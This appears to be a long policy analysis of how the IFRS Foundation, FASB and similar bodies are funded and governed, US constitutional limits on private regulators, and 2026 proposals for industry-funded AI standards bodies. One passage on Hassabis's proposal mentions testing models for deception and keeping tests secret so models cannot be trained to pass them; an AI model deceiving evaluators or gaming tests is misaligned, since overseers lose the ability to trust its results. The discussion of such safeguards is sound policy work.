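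The demand about prudence was the more serious of the two. A pay cut would not have changed the standards, but the IASB relies on its basic principles when it writes new standards. Even the SEC did not ask FASB to change its accounting principles when it held up FASB's budget.

Williams also reports that the Commission's contribution fell from £7.1 million in 2012 to £4.2 million in 2017. The 2012 figure may include other European contributions, because the €5 million a year that the Commission had proposed was worth much less than £7.1 million. The Commission also continued its support after the dispute over prudence, giving £4.3 million in 2020. The fall therefore isn't good evidence that Europe punished the IASB.

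The European Commission still has a regular opportunity to raise objections, because it reports each year on the foundation's activities and governance and on whether the funding programme remains relevant. Individual countries can also withhold money. O'Reilly's book describes France as reluctant to contribute when it disagreed with the IASB.

In a 2011 strategy review, the foundation acknowledged that major donors might tempt it to give them "special consideration", and that an unhappy donor could stop paying.

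### To whom should the IASB answer?

Critics who say the IASB lacks accountability disagree about who should hold it to account. During a review of the foundation's constitution in 2004, many European organisations argued that countries already using IFRS should have more trustees or board members. The French bank BNP Paribas wrote that international standards would be legitimate only if the countries that had adopted them also prepared and approved them. The Banque de France, France's central bank, complained that the IASB sometimes kept a proposal even when commenters agreed in their criticism of it.

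The trustees refused to give countries that used IFRS special weight when allocating seats. They argued that taking seats away from countries that had not adopted the standards would give them less reason to adopt. That makes sense for an organisation that wanted the United States and other large economies to join. But it also meant Americans could help oversee rules that American companies did not have to follow, while paying little of the cost of setting them.

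Véron had the opposite concern, that the foundation was becoming too accountable to governments when company accounts exist mainly to inform investors. Governments often favour the companies that prepare the accounts, and national regulators ultimately answer to governments. He also pointed out that only governments can force companies to pay, so a system of national levies depends on each government's continued support. He argued that this was much the same in practice as voluntary funding by governments.

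He proposed giving investors seats on the Monitoring Board and eventually a majority of them. Voluntary contributions from investment firms would gradually replace the existing funding. Investors' interests are closer to the foundation's purpose than those of the companies that follow its standards. However, Ruder and colleagues noted that the foundation had already struggled to involve investors. They suggested this was because a better standard brings each investor only a small benefit but may require large changes at the companies that have to follow it. Investment firms could also use the standards without contributing, as most companies had done before 2006.

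The IFRS Foundation replies that it is formally accountable to public authorities, that its board members are independent of commercial interests, and that the IASB consults widely and works in the open. It also stresses that it cannot impose IFRS, because each country decides which standards its companies must use. SEC staff criticised the Foundation's funding but said its governance "appears to strike a reasonable balance" between oversight and independence, according to IAS Plus' *SEC staff report on IFRS*.

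Open consultation does not stop people from promoting their own interests. Kabir reviewed 75 studies of the IASB published from 2002 to 2023 and concluded that both the board and participants in its consultations behaved in ways consistent with private interest theory, which assumes that people try to shape rules to their own advantage. The review does not show that any particular donor bought a standard.

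The foundation's point about national choice is stronger, but it applies mostly to countries that have not yet adopted IFRS. Once thousands of companies have moved their accounts to IFRS, a government that dislikes one rule can't easily switch to another system. It can refuse or alter individual standards, and Véron expected several national "dialects" of IFRS to persist for at least some time. Refusing or altering standards gives a country some control over the rules its companies follow, but makes their accounts harder to compare across countries.

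## 2021–2026: A second board strains the IFRS Foundation's funding

In 2021 the IFRS Foundation's trustees created a sustainability board, the ISSB, while they were still trying to get countries to pay for the IASB. Countries had no duty to pay for either board.

The trustees also brought several existing sustainability standard setters into the IFRS Foundation. The foundation had 160 staff in 2021 and 369 at the end of 2024, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

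### Who paid to start the ISSB

Much of what the foundation calls seed funding came from four countries. The Canadian federal and provincial governments and private companies supported an office in Montreal, German public and private institutions supported one in Frankfurt, and China's finance ministry supported one in Beijing. In Japan, the parent body of the national standard setter continued to pay for an office in Tokyo.

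The agreements include commitments about activities and staff in each place, which give the funders some say over where the foundation employs people. That is much less serious than a say over what a standard requires. A government can also justify paying for an office in its own country more easily than sending money to London, where the IASB is based.

Charitable foundations also gave £6.6 million in 2025, almost all of it for the ISSB. The IKEA Foundation and the Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation each gave more than £1 million. These donors don't report under the standards, so they have no profits to protect, but they may have strong views about what companies should disclose. Many of their grants support specific projects, and the IFRS Foundation can count the money as income only when it meets the grant's conditions. A donor that pays for one project therefore influences what the ISSB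 has the staff to work on, even if it has no say in the result.

### The accounts for 2025

The foundation's total income in 2025 was £66.1 million, 2 percent less than the year before. The table shows where it came from.

| Source | IASB | ISSB | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jurisdictions, including seed funding | £13.5 million | £14.3 million | £27.8 million | 42% |
| Philanthropy | £0.04 million | £6.6 million | £6.6 million | 10% |
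| Companies, accounting firms and others | £2.6 million | £2.5 million | £5.1 million | 8% |
| Licensing, publications and other earned revenue | £12.2 million | £14.4 million | £26.5 million | 40% |
| Total income | £28.3 million | £37.8 million | £66.1 million | |

"Jurisdictions" includes companies as well as governments. In Germany, for example, companies such as Siemens and Deutsche Bank still made voluntary payments through the national standard setter.

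In 2025, contributors in Canada gave the most, £4.9 million, followed by those in Britain (£4.8 million), Germany (£4.5 million), China (£4.1 million) and the United States (£3.7 million). The American total was up from £0.4 million in 2020, but most of the large American donors were charitable foundations, so the increase added little to the IASB's funding. The European Commission gave £2.6 million, down from £4.3 million in 2020.

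International accounting firms gave £3.4 million, which was 9 percent of contributions, down from 13 percent in 2020, and only 5 percent of total income. But national branches of the same firms also paid through the German, Canadian and South Korean schemes, and the four largest firms pay yearly licence fees on top of their donations. Licensing brought in £20.3 million, or 31 percent of income, from customers who use the standards in their own products and work. The four firms' share of that isn't published, so outsiders can't tell how much the foundation depends on them. Miller and Bahnson wondered whether some of FASB's publication sales were really donations, and the same question applies to the firms' licence fees.

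The foundation ended the year with a surplus of £1.3 million, after a loss of £1.6 million in 2024. Some of the improvement was temporary, because South Korea's £2 million covered two years and the foundation had put off hiring and technology projects until 2026.

The surplus also came entirely from the ISSB, which took in £2.5 million more than it spent, while the IASB ran a £1.4 million deficit. The ISSB's income included £8.1 million of seed funding due to run out in 2026. Without that money, the ISSB would have had a deficit of about £5.6 million.

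The foundation had £49.2 million in reserves, enough for about nine months of spending. It calculated that its revenue would have to fall by 57 percent for it to exhaust its available funds by June 2027. Its managers still ranked funding as the organisation's greatest risk.

### Fewer staff and unpaid trustees

The trustees began reviewing the foundation's operations in 2024. The cost review that followed aimed to cut staff costs by 15 percent over two years. The foundation removed 76 jobs, created some new ones and ended 2025 with 321 staff. Nobody got a pay rise that year. All 22 trustees waived their fees, which had cost £640,000 in 2024.

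The trustees also decided to shrink both boards from 14 members to 10 by the end of 2028. Each board already had only 12 members at the end of 2025. An ordinary member costs an average of £517,000 a year, including benefits and employer taxes, so removing eight seats would save roughly £4.1 million a year, about half of the seed funding that was due to end.

Unpaid trustees save money, but people with a salary elsewhere can more easily afford to do the job, and contributors pay some of those salaries. Koushik Chatterjee, a trustee, is the chief financial officer of Tata Steel, which gave all of India's £76,205 in 2025. Sukjoon Lee, a trustee until the end of that year, chaired NongHyup Financial Group, a South Korean contributor. These sums are small, but the trustees choose the members of both boards.

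### The SEC's warning

In September 2025 Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman, told a conference in Paris that the SEC might have to review its 2007 decision to let foreign companies file IFRS accounts without reconciling them to GAAP. IPE quotes him as saying that one reason for that decision might no longer hold if the IASB did not receive "full, stable funding".

Besides wanting money for the IASB, he urged the foundation to put financial accounting ahead of "specious and speculative issues", apparently meaning the ISSB's work, in a longer extract published by Disclosure Hub (2025). He also did not want accounting standards to become a back door for political or social agendas.

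The SEC did not contribute to the foundation, so Atkins could not withhold funding, but he could threaten to withdraw the SEC's recognition of IFRS. Withdrawing recognition would not directly reduce the foundation's income, but it would give foreign companies listed in the United States a good reason to ask their own governments to fund the IASB properly.

Levitt's similar threat in 1996 carried more weight because FASB depended on the SEC alone, whereas more than 140 jurisdictions would keep using IFRS whatever the SEC did. Carrying out the newer threat could also hurt American markets, because some foreign companies might list their shares elsewhere to avoid the extra work.

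Atkins was right that the IASB's funding had not become stable. Eighteen years after the SEC's decision, the foundation still described all its contributions as voluntary in its accounts. The IASB received £16.1 million in contributions in 2025, compared with £18.5 million for the whole foundation in 2020, when the IASB was its only board. The fall was larger after adjusting for inflation. Low US funding was part of the problem, since the Americas as a whole supplied only 10 percent of the IASB's contributions.

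His case against the ISSB was weaker. Contributors choose which board their money supports, so the ISSB's £23.4 million in contributions would not have gone to the IASB if the ISSB had closed. The ISSB also helps pay for shared departments such as finance and technology, and the IASB would have to cover some of that share without it. Still, the trustees were asking many of the same countries to fund both boards, and a finance ministry with a fixed amount to give might well choose the newer one. The accounts can't show how often that happened.

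The trustees met six weeks after the speech and, according to the IFRS Foundation, discussed feedback from the SEC. The Foundation did not publish a point-by-point answer, but it stressed that the two boards had separate funding and that both wrote standards for investors. It also admitted that the IASB's funding from jurisdictions had lost spending power, partly because some had reduced or ended their contributions. Just over a quarter of the jurisdictions that required IFRS were paying for the IASB. The trustees wanted a "fair share" model in which all of them would pay.

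The next annual report broke down the foundation's spending by board, which the IFRS Foundation (2026) said would make its use of money more transparent. The breakdown may have been a response to the SEC. The staff cuts had started in April 2025, five months before the speech, so they were not a response to it.

Nothing in the trustees' reports of their March and June 2026 meetings suggests that the SEC has started to review the 2007 decision. Atkins held the SEC's seat on the Monitoring Board at the end of 2025, so the agency could press the trustees from inside the oversight system as well as from outside.

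### The five-year plan

In March 2026 the trustees again said they wanted existing contributors to raise their payments in line with inflation, and every jurisdiction using IFRS to contribute (IFRS Foundation, 2026). If the European Commission raised its 2025 payment in line with inflation, it would still pay much less than it did in 2020. In June the IFRS Foundation (2026) reported that Canada's government had renewed its support for the ISSB.

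The IFRS Foundation (2026) announced a five-year operating and financing plan in August. Money committed by charitable foundations, governments and others, together with what the ISSB earned, was now enough to provide "a path" for the ISSB's work through 2031. The foundation expects the countries that adopt the ISSB's standards to take over more of the cost after that.

Swiss authorities and private donors are also supporting a new Geneva office, which is due to open in mid-2027 and will become the ISSB's official seat. The foundation will not identify all the contributors and their payments until it publishes its 2026 annual report.

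The IASB's funding is less certain. The plan lets it draw on the foundation's reserves for a time while the trustees look for money from jurisdictions that use the standards, "capital market participants" that benefit from them, and licensing. So a year after Atkins asked the foundation to put the IASB first, the ISSB had the more secure income. Governments and charities were willing to pay for the ISSB, and the trustees can't move that money to the IASB, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean the trustees preferred the ISSB.

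Each of the IASB's three funding sources has a drawback. Most jurisdictions that require the standards don't contribute. Market participants include investors, whose interests are close to the IASB's purpose, but the term could also cover the companies that report under its rules. Licensing is probably the safest source, because a customer loses something by refusing to pay. But higher licence fees would make it more expensive to use standards that the foundation describes as a global public good.

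### Smaller boards

On the same day, the trustees proposed changes to the foundation's constitution that would let them make the cuts to the boards. The IFRS Foundation (2026) cites money as one reason in its consultation paper, saying that the boards have to be sustainable within its available resources. Each board would normally have eight to 12 members, and the trustees expect 10 from 2028.

The IASB currently reserves four seats each for Asia–Oceania, Europe and the Americas, one for Africa and one for a member from anywhere. Under the proposal, the three large regions would have two each and Africa would keep its one. The remaining seats, three on a board of 10, could go to people from anywhere as long as the board stayed balanced overall.

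The Australian accounting body CPA Australia thinks a smaller board with fewer members from Asia–Oceania could be less able to develop global standards (Umesh, 2026, *CPA Australia opposes plan to reduce IASB membership*). The region also has a financial argument, because it supplied 37 percent of the IASB's contributions in 2025 but would have the same number of reserved seats as the Americas, which supplied 10 percent. The trustees would answer that members don't represent their regions. Keeping seats separate from contributions protects the board's independence but may make it harder for the trustees to raise money.

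The trustees also want to change the voting rule. A board with 13 members or fewer currently needs eight votes to issue a standard, so three opponents could block one on a board of 10. The new rule would require a simple majority plus one, with a minimum of five votes.

| Board | Votes needed | Votes that can block a standard |
|---|---|---|
| 14 members, current rule | 9 | 6 |
| 10 members, current rule | 8 | 3 |
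| 10 members, proposed rule | 7 | 4 |
| 8 members, proposed rule | 6 | 3 |

An abstention counts as a vote against. The new rule keeps a smaller board from deadlocking, but four members could block a standard, which now takes six on a full board. Each appointment would therefore matter more to anyone trying to prevent a change.

A less noticeable amendment would let the trustees renew a member's term more than once, for shorter periods, as long as the total normally stayed within eight years. The trustees say this would give them flexibility. Some members would also have to seek the trustees' approval more often, which would give them more reason to avoid upsetting the trustees.

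The consultation closed on November 16, 2026. The trustees said they would consider the comments before deciding on the final wording, but they had already decided in 2025 to make the boards smaller and were consulting only on how to do it.

### Approving Steven Maijoor

In August 2026 the foundation announced that Steven Maijoor would lead its trustees and that Sam Woods would lead the IASB, as Cohn (2026) reported in *New chairs named for IASB, IFRS Foundation*. Only Maijoor's appointment needed the Monitoring Board's approval.

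The Monitoring Board already knew Maijoor well. He was a senior supervisor at the Dutch central bank and had started a second term as a trustee in January 2026. In 2025 he chaired the committee that checks whether the two boards follow their own procedures. An outsider with close ties to a large contributor would have been a harder test of whether the Monitoring Board was willing to reject a candidate.

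The approval still gave regulators a say in whether Maijoor would lead the trustees as they try to carry out the five-year plan. The SEC and the European Commission, which had pressed the foundation over its money or its standards, both sit on the board, so they helped approve the person who would have to deal with them.

The regulators had no veto over Woods, although he will have a vote on new accounting standards and Maijoor will not.

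## 2010–2026: What US constitutional law allows a private body funded by a compulsory fee

In 2003 the FAF's lawyer thought a company might sue over the fee that funds FASB because a private foundation, rather than a federal agency, oversaw FASB. The Supreme Court has never ruled on that fee, but since 2010 it has ruled on who can fire the heads of regulatory bodies and who can set a compulsory charge. Older cases cover whether a private body's rules can bind companies. A law creating a similar body for AI would have to satisfy all these rulings.

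### Who can fire the people in charge

The PCAOB inspected the accounting firm Beckstead and Watts, criticised its auditing and opened a formal investigation. The firm and a nonprofit it belonged to sued, arguing that the PCAOB was unconstitutional. The SEC could remove a PCAOB member only for good cause, such as wilfully breaking the law or failing without excuse to enforce it. Both sides agreed that the president could remove SEC commissioners only for cause.

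In *Free Enterprise Fund v. Public Company Accounting Oversight Board* (2010), the Supreme Court held 5–4 that two layers of protection from removal were unconstitutional, because they left the president unable to hold anyone responsible for what the PCAOB did. The Court struck down only the PCAOB members' protection. The SEC could now fire them at will, but the PCAOB otherwise carried on as before.

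The government argued that the SEC had enough control through its other powers over the PCAOB. The majority replied that altering a board's budget is not a meaningful way to control one of its members. That is right about individuals, but the SEC's cuts to the PCAOB in 2026 show how much an agency can do to a whole board through the board's budget.

By law, the PCAOB is a private nonprofit corporation whose members and staff are not government employees. But both sides agreed that it was "part of the Government" for constitutional purposes, so the Court did not have to decide the point. Chief Justice John Roberts contrasted it with self-regulatory organizations, the private bodies that write and enforce rules for their own members under an agency's oversight, because the government had created the PCAOB and appointed its members. Congress therefore can't put a body's leaders beyond the president's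 control just by calling it a private nonprofit.

The second case went much further. In March 2025 President Trump fired two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law. The statute allowed removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and he cited none of these. Rebecca Slaughter, one of the two, sued to get her job back.

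In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that Federal Trade Commission (FTC) commissioner Rebecca Slaughter's protection from removal was unconstitutional. It overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had upheld that protection. The FTC makes binding rules, decides cases against businesses and sues in federal court. The majority considered all of this executive power and concluded that the president must be able to fire the people who use it.

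The Court did not say exactly where executive power ends. Its ruling did not cover the Federal Reserve, whose governors kept their protection in a separate decision the same day, or specialised courts such as the Tax Court. Five of the six justices in the majority also said that Congress can create a body without giving it any executive power, citing the Boy Scouts of America and Georgetown University as examples.

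### What this means for the SEC

The ruling in *Slaughter* applies directly only to the FTC. The SEC is unusual because its statute never protected its commissioners from removal. Justice Neil Gorsuch pointed this out in a separate opinion, adding that the lack of protection had generally not prevented them from being independent "until today".

The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) finds that the president can likely now remove the members of dozens of commissions at will. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, who dissented, thought the ruling would upset the structure of the SEC and other agencies, according to the ABA Journal. These are predictions, because the Court has not heard a case about the firing of an SEC commissioner, but a fired commissioner would have few legal arguments left.

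If they are right, the president can fire SEC commissioners, who can fire PCAOB members. The Congressional Research Service considers it unsettled whether a president can directly remove officials whom an agency appointed, such as PCAOB members.

FASB is further from presidential control, because neither the president nor the SEC appoints its members, so neither has an obvious power to fire them. But the SEC still reviews FASB's fee, and the SEC gained a larger role in appointments while the 2007 review was pending. A president who disliked a standard could now ask the commissioners to delay a fee review because of it, and replace any who refused.

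Congress could respond by limiting how agencies act, since the Supreme Court has never questioned its power to set general procedures for them. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a quorum of commissioners, or a supermajority vote that would need some support from the minority party. It acknowledges that such rules might stop an agency from acting at all. That would hurt FASB, which can't send out its invoices until the SEC finishes its review. A deadline after which the fee took effect automatically would protect FASB better.

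The majority in *Slaughter* doubted that independent agencies had ever been independent of politics. It argued that insulating an agency from the president often just gives Congress more influence over it. FASB's experience gives this argument some support, because House Republicans tried to block FASB's budget review over the income tax standard.

### Whether someone other than Congress can set the charge

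American telecommunications companies have to pay into a Universal Service Fund, which subsidises phone and internet service for poor households, rural areas, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. Congress did not set the amount. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) works out a new rate every quarter:

**Contribution factor = the fund's projected expenses ÷ the projected revenue of all contributing companies**

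The rate for the first quarter of 2022 was 25.2 percent, so a company expecting $100 million of revenue owed $25.2 million, which it could pass on to its customers. A private nonprofit, the Universal Service Administrative Company, collects the money and prepares the projections. An association of telecommunications companies owns it, so it resembles an industry-run AI body more closely than FASB does.

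Consumers' Research, another nonprofit, asked the FCC to set the rate at zero and then went to court. It argued that the payments were taxes, and that Congress can't let an agency raise a tax without fixing a rate, a cap or something equivalent. A federal appeals court struck the scheme down for a different reason. It thought Congress had handed power to the FCC and the FCC had handed power to a private company, and that the combination was unconstitutional even if neither step was on its own.

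The Supreme Court reversed this by six votes to three in *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Justice Elena Kagan's opinion applied the usual test for delegated power, which requires Congress to supply an "intelligible principle" that makes clear the policy to follow and the limits of the agency's authority. She held that the same test applies whether a charge is a tax or a fee.

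The law told the FCC to collect what was "sufficient" for the subsidies. Kagan read that word as both a minimum and a maximum, so the FCC could not raise more than the programs needed. The maximum was a real limit because Congress had also specified whom the programs were for and what kinds of service they could cover. She thought requiring a numerical cap would work badly, because it would uphold a law with an enormous cap that left the agency free to do almost anything and strike down one that set tight limits in words.

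Gorsuch, writing for the three dissenters, thought a tax law probably had to set a rate, though a cap might be enough. Little precedent supports them. *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, a comment in the Harvard Law Review, notes that the Court has only twice struck down a statute for giving away legislative power, both times in 1935.

Kagan's reasoning helps FASB because the Sarbanes-Oxley Act also ties the fee to what the body needs, by capping it at budgeted expenses, and Congress wrote the formula for dividing it among companies. Atkins' complaint that the PCAOB's fee "functions as a tax" would not matter under this test.

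But the FCC approves the private company's budget, whereas the FAF approves FASB's and the SEC only reviews the fee. A cap equal to the budget is a weaker limit when the organisation that receives the money also writes the budget. A company challenging FASB's fee would probably make this argument first. FASB could answer that the SEC reviews the fee every year.

The Court expects more guidance from Congress when a power affects the whole economy than when it covers a narrow technical matter. A fee to pay for reporting rules looks closer to a narrow technical matter. A fee for a body that decides which AI models companies may release would be harder to defend without detailed instructions from Congress.

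### Whether a private body's rules can bind

The private nondelegation doctrine limits the power that Congress or an agency can give to private parties. It comes mainly from two coal cases. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let certain coal producers set rules for the rest of the industry, because it gave power to private parties whose interests often conflicted with those of the businesses they regulated. Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins*, the Court upheld a law under which private parties could only propose rules, which a government agency could approve, reject or change.

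A private body can therefore do the drafting, but an agency must keep final authority. The Supreme Court applied this rule to the Universal Service Administrative Company in 2025 and found it "broadly subordinate" to the FCC. The FCC appoints the company's directors, approves its budget and can change its projections before publishing the rate. The FCC then has 14 more days to revise the rate, which is treated as approved if the FCC does nothing. The majority accepted this arrangement, although the FCC had already reviewed the figures by the time its silence counted as approval.

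FINRA is more exposed to this doctrine because it punishes brokers as well as writing their rules. In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled on a case brought by Alpine Securities, a brokerage that FINRA was trying to expel. The court held that Alpine would probably win its argument that FINRA could not expel it before the SEC could review the decision. Expulsion can destroy a firm at once, so a later review may come too late. The ruling was preliminary and fairly narrow. The court did not find FINRA unconstitutional, and it let the disciplinary case continue.

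Rules raise the same problem as punishments. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) says that a self-regulatory organization's rules can't take effect without government approval, and that some courts have indicated the supervising agency must also be able to edit them. The SEC can edit the rules of the organizations it supervises, though it rarely does.

### Why FASB is different

FASB can't fine or expel anyone. The SEC's recognition makes FASB's standards binding, and the SEC decides whether to act against a company that breaks them. The table compares FASB's position with that of two other bodies whose structures the Court has examined.

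| | PCAOB | Universal Service Administrative Company | FASB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints its leaders | SEC | FCC | FAF trustees |
| Agency's power over its money | Approves the budget | Approves the budget | Reviews the fee |
| Agency's power over its work | Approves its rules | Approves its figures each quarter | Recognises its standards in advance and can override them |

FASB is under the least government control of the three. No official appoints its members, so a court is unlikely to treat it as part of the government, which is how both sides treated the PCAOB. But a private body must be subordinate to an agency if its work is to bind others, and the SEC doesn't vote on each FASB standard before it takes effect.

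FASB's best defence is that the SEC can override any standard and write its own. On this view, the SEC has adopted FASB's work and can stop at any time. A challenger would reply that the FCC reviews every figure before companies have to pay, whereas an accounting standard becomes binding without any action by the SEC. The Supreme Court's cases don't settle which view is right. The SEC's long practice of relying on private standard setters would probably help FASB, and the SEC could remove most of the weakness in FASB's position by formally approving each standard.

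### Would a FINRA for AI survive?

Several proposals in 2026 would give a body modelled on FINRA authority over frontier developers. In August 2026, Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law examined the idea in *Move Fast and Delegate Things*. His abstract, printed in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026), begins with the case in favour. The government has less AI expertise than the developers, its procedures are too slow for the pace of the technology, and its institutions are badly suited to the investment that a science of AI testing needs. Other countries may also be more willing to accept evaluations from an independent system than from one the US government runs alone.

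Frazier calls this a serious but incomplete argument for giving private experts substantial regulatory authority. He writes that audited self-regulation has failed repeatedly and faces constitutional barriers that its supporters may not fully acknowledge. His point about constitutional barriers fits the case law. The arguments about expertise and speed are practical, and in 2010 the Supreme Court repeated an older warning that convenience and efficiency will not save an unconstitutional arrangement. The private nondelegation doctrine also undercuts the argument about speed, because an agency must be able to review the rules, and perhaps the most severe penalties, before they take effect.

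Thomas is more optimistic. He argues that after *Slaughter* no federal agency can be formally independent, so independence has to come from a private nonprofit board, whose members the president can't remove. *Slaughter* did not involve a private body, so the claim about private boards is his inference.

Thomas is probably right about removal, provided the board really is private. The Supreme Court based its removal rule on the president's responsibility for people who use executive power on the government's behalf. If Congress created the AI body and a federal agency appointed its members, as with the PCAOB, a court could well treat it as part of the government and apply the rule. Thomas would let only the board remove its own members, which helps, but he accepts that either the statute or a selection committee would have to choose the first independent members.

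Enforcement makes this harder. The majority in *Slaughter* wrote that an agency uses executive power when it "executes" a congressional mandate against private parties. A board that tested models and penalised developers under a federal statute would do something very similar. Its defenders would have to show that it only assisted an agency that made the real decisions, but stronger evidence of that would make the board look less independent.

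The agency supervising the board would answer to the president. Thomas concedes that any supervisor will be under political control, and in his design the supervisor approves the board's rules and budget. A president who couldn't fire the board's members could still fire the head of the agency and appoint someone who would reject the board's rules or cut its budget, which might leave the members in office with little power.

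Private status still gives a board more protection than a federal commission now has, though much less than Thomas's point about removal suggests. A new president could replace the leaders of a federal agency within days, but would have to wait for seats on a private board to fall vacant. The supervising agency would also have to decide separately to reject the board's rules, and Congress could require it to give reasons and could allow the board to challenge them in court.

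A body that only wrote the rules for AI safety reports would be less open to constitutional challenge than an AI regulator modeled on FINRA. It could not expel a developer or block a model, so the problem in the Alpine case would not arise. A federal agency would have to adopt and enforce the body's standards, and the president could fire the people who ran that agency.

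## 2026: Plans for AI standards bodies paid for by AI companies

A body that only wrote rules for safety reports would face the fewest constitutional problems, but most of the plans that AI companies backed in 2026 were for bodies that would do more. Google and the head of its AI lab each proposed a federally supervised body that would also check or test models, and the Treasury worked on a similar idea. After the government's effort stalled, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic began preparing their own body without government supervision.

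### Google's white paper

Google's white paper *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (June 2026) proposed a "frontier AI regulatory organization" (FARO). Any company that had developed a frontier model would become a member, and the industry would fund it. The board would combine independent directors with industry representatives, but Google did not say in what proportion or who would appoint them. A federal agency would supervise the body, and Google suggested the departments of Commerce, Treasury or Energy.

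FARO would set reporting rules and oversee checks on whether developers followed them. Each developer would publish a framework with its risk thresholds, safeguards, security practices and plans for responding to incidents. It would hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it had followed its framework, and before releasing a materially new model it would attest to FARO that it had. At first, auditors would not judge whether the framework itself was good enough. Google expected audits to cover the models themselves once FARO had agreed on model standards.

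The audit terms are generous to the companies. Auditors would work from a predefined set of documents. A company could respond to the findings and plan its corrections before the auditor finalised the report, which would go to FARO in confidence. Google has a fair reason for the secrecy, since an audit might reveal security weaknesses. But the public would learn less than investors do from a financial audit, because a public company must publish its auditor's opinion with its accounts.

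Google compared FARO to several existing bodies, including FINRA, the PCAOB and the organisation that sets reliability rules for the North American power grid. It described them all as industry-funded bodies that make rules for their own members. The PCAOB fits that description poorly, because most of its money comes from issuers and brokers rather than the audit firms it oversees. Under Google's plan, the companies that followed the rules would also fund the body that wrote them.

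### Hassabis's essay and the Treasury plan

On July 14 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, made a more ambitious proposal in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He called for an American standards body modelled on FINRA and under federal oversight, though he did not name an agency to supervise it. The money would "likely mostly come from industry", because the body would need excellent technical staff and enough computing power to test models on a large scale. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers, but he did not say who would pick them.

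The body's main work would be testing. Developers would share a model up to 30 days before release, and the body would work with federal agencies and national laboratories to check it for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and for signs of deception. Sharing would be voluntary at first. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. Reporting was a smaller part of the plan, under which the body would encourage developers to publish model cards, which give a model's technical details, and to follow other good practices.

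Hassabis addressed one conflict of interest. The developers would help design the first tests, but he wanted the body eventually to write its own and keep those tests secret from the developers, so that nobody could train a model to pass them. He did not suggest making the body's funding similarly independent of the developers.

He also thought the body might coordinate a slowdown in AI development if the situation became serious enough. FASB has never had the power to do anything like that, or to keep a product off the market.

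Three days after the essay, news came out that the White House was reviewing a similar plan. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, had helped develop it, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). The new regulator would vet models and, like FINRA, report to the SEC. AI companies wanted more predictable oversight. In June, export controls had led Anthropic to disable two models temporarily, and OpenAI had significantly changed another at the government's request.

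The plan would also have let Wall Street firms, which were worried about cyberattacks, help set the safety standards, giving a say to companies that a badly tested model could harm. But nobody had settled who would pay for the regulator or what tests it would run, and the reports didn't say who would appoint its board. The SEC's role was also unclear, because OpenAI and Anthropic were privately held and the SEC's power over what companies report mainly covers issuers.

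Other technology companies opposed the idea. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, reportedly advised President Trump against it, according to KZTV's *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (2026). *谷歌、OpenAI、Anthropic据称拟共建“前沿AI标准局”* (2026), by the Chinese news service Cailian Press (财联社), describes a draft executive order that would have created such a body. The draft lacked enough support inside the administration, which had in effect shelved it by the end of the summer.

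### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Representatives of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had been meeting as a working group since July. The White House told them to agree on standards within the industry before the government got more involved, 李 reports in the Chinese article *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. On September 15 OpenAI confirmed that it was working with the other two on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

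Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies were going ahead "on their own, without government oversight". They hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, and tentatively planned to call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

The Authority would write some reporting rules, including rules on how developers disclose safety and security incidents. 李 adds that it would support outside testing before a model's release, specify how developers should carry out their existing voluntary commitments, and accredit auditors. The working group had not decided whether the Authority should test models itself. Some members thought the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already does some of this testing, might not have the resources to keep up.

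More is known about possible leaders than about the funding. The three companies had reportedly approached Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser until June 2026, about becoming chief executive. The working group also discussed Arati Prabhakar, who had led President Biden's science office, and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice for senior posts. Its candidates for scientific adviser included Beth Barnes, who founded the AI evaluation group METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Some of the people on the list had not yet been contacted. The Authority would have to decide whether its appointees could keep positions like Christiano's board seat. FASB's members had to cut their ties with former employers from the day the board opened.

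李 gives no budget, no formula for dividing the cost and no method for appointing a board. The three founders would presumably pay, at least to begin with. They did something similar in 2023, when they and Microsoft formed the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that set up an AI safety fund of more than $10 million, according to 财联社. FASB's budget for 2026 alone is about five times that.

The Authority does not appear to have launched by early December 2026. The table compares its founders' plans with the earlier proposals and with FASB in 2001, its last full year before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

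| | Google's FARO | Hassabis's body | Treasury plan | Standards Authority | FASB in 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Industry | Mostly industry | Unclear | Probably its founders | Buyers of its publications, and donors |
| Who appoints the board | Not specified | Not specified | Not reported | Not reported | Trustees, many of them nominated by sponsoring organisations |
| Public supervisor | A federal agency | The federal government | SEC | None | SEC |
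| Reporting rules | Yes | Encourages good practice | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
| Testing or checking | Audits of procedures, later of models | Tests models | Would vet models, method unclear | Undecided | None |

Even when FASB was partly funded by donations, it had protections the Authority would lack. FASB earned more from publications than from donors, so it could have survived the loss of a large donor. If the Authority's three founders paid equal shares and it had no other income, one departure would cost it a third of its budget. Everyone involved would know this, so a founder could influence the Authority without threatening to leave.

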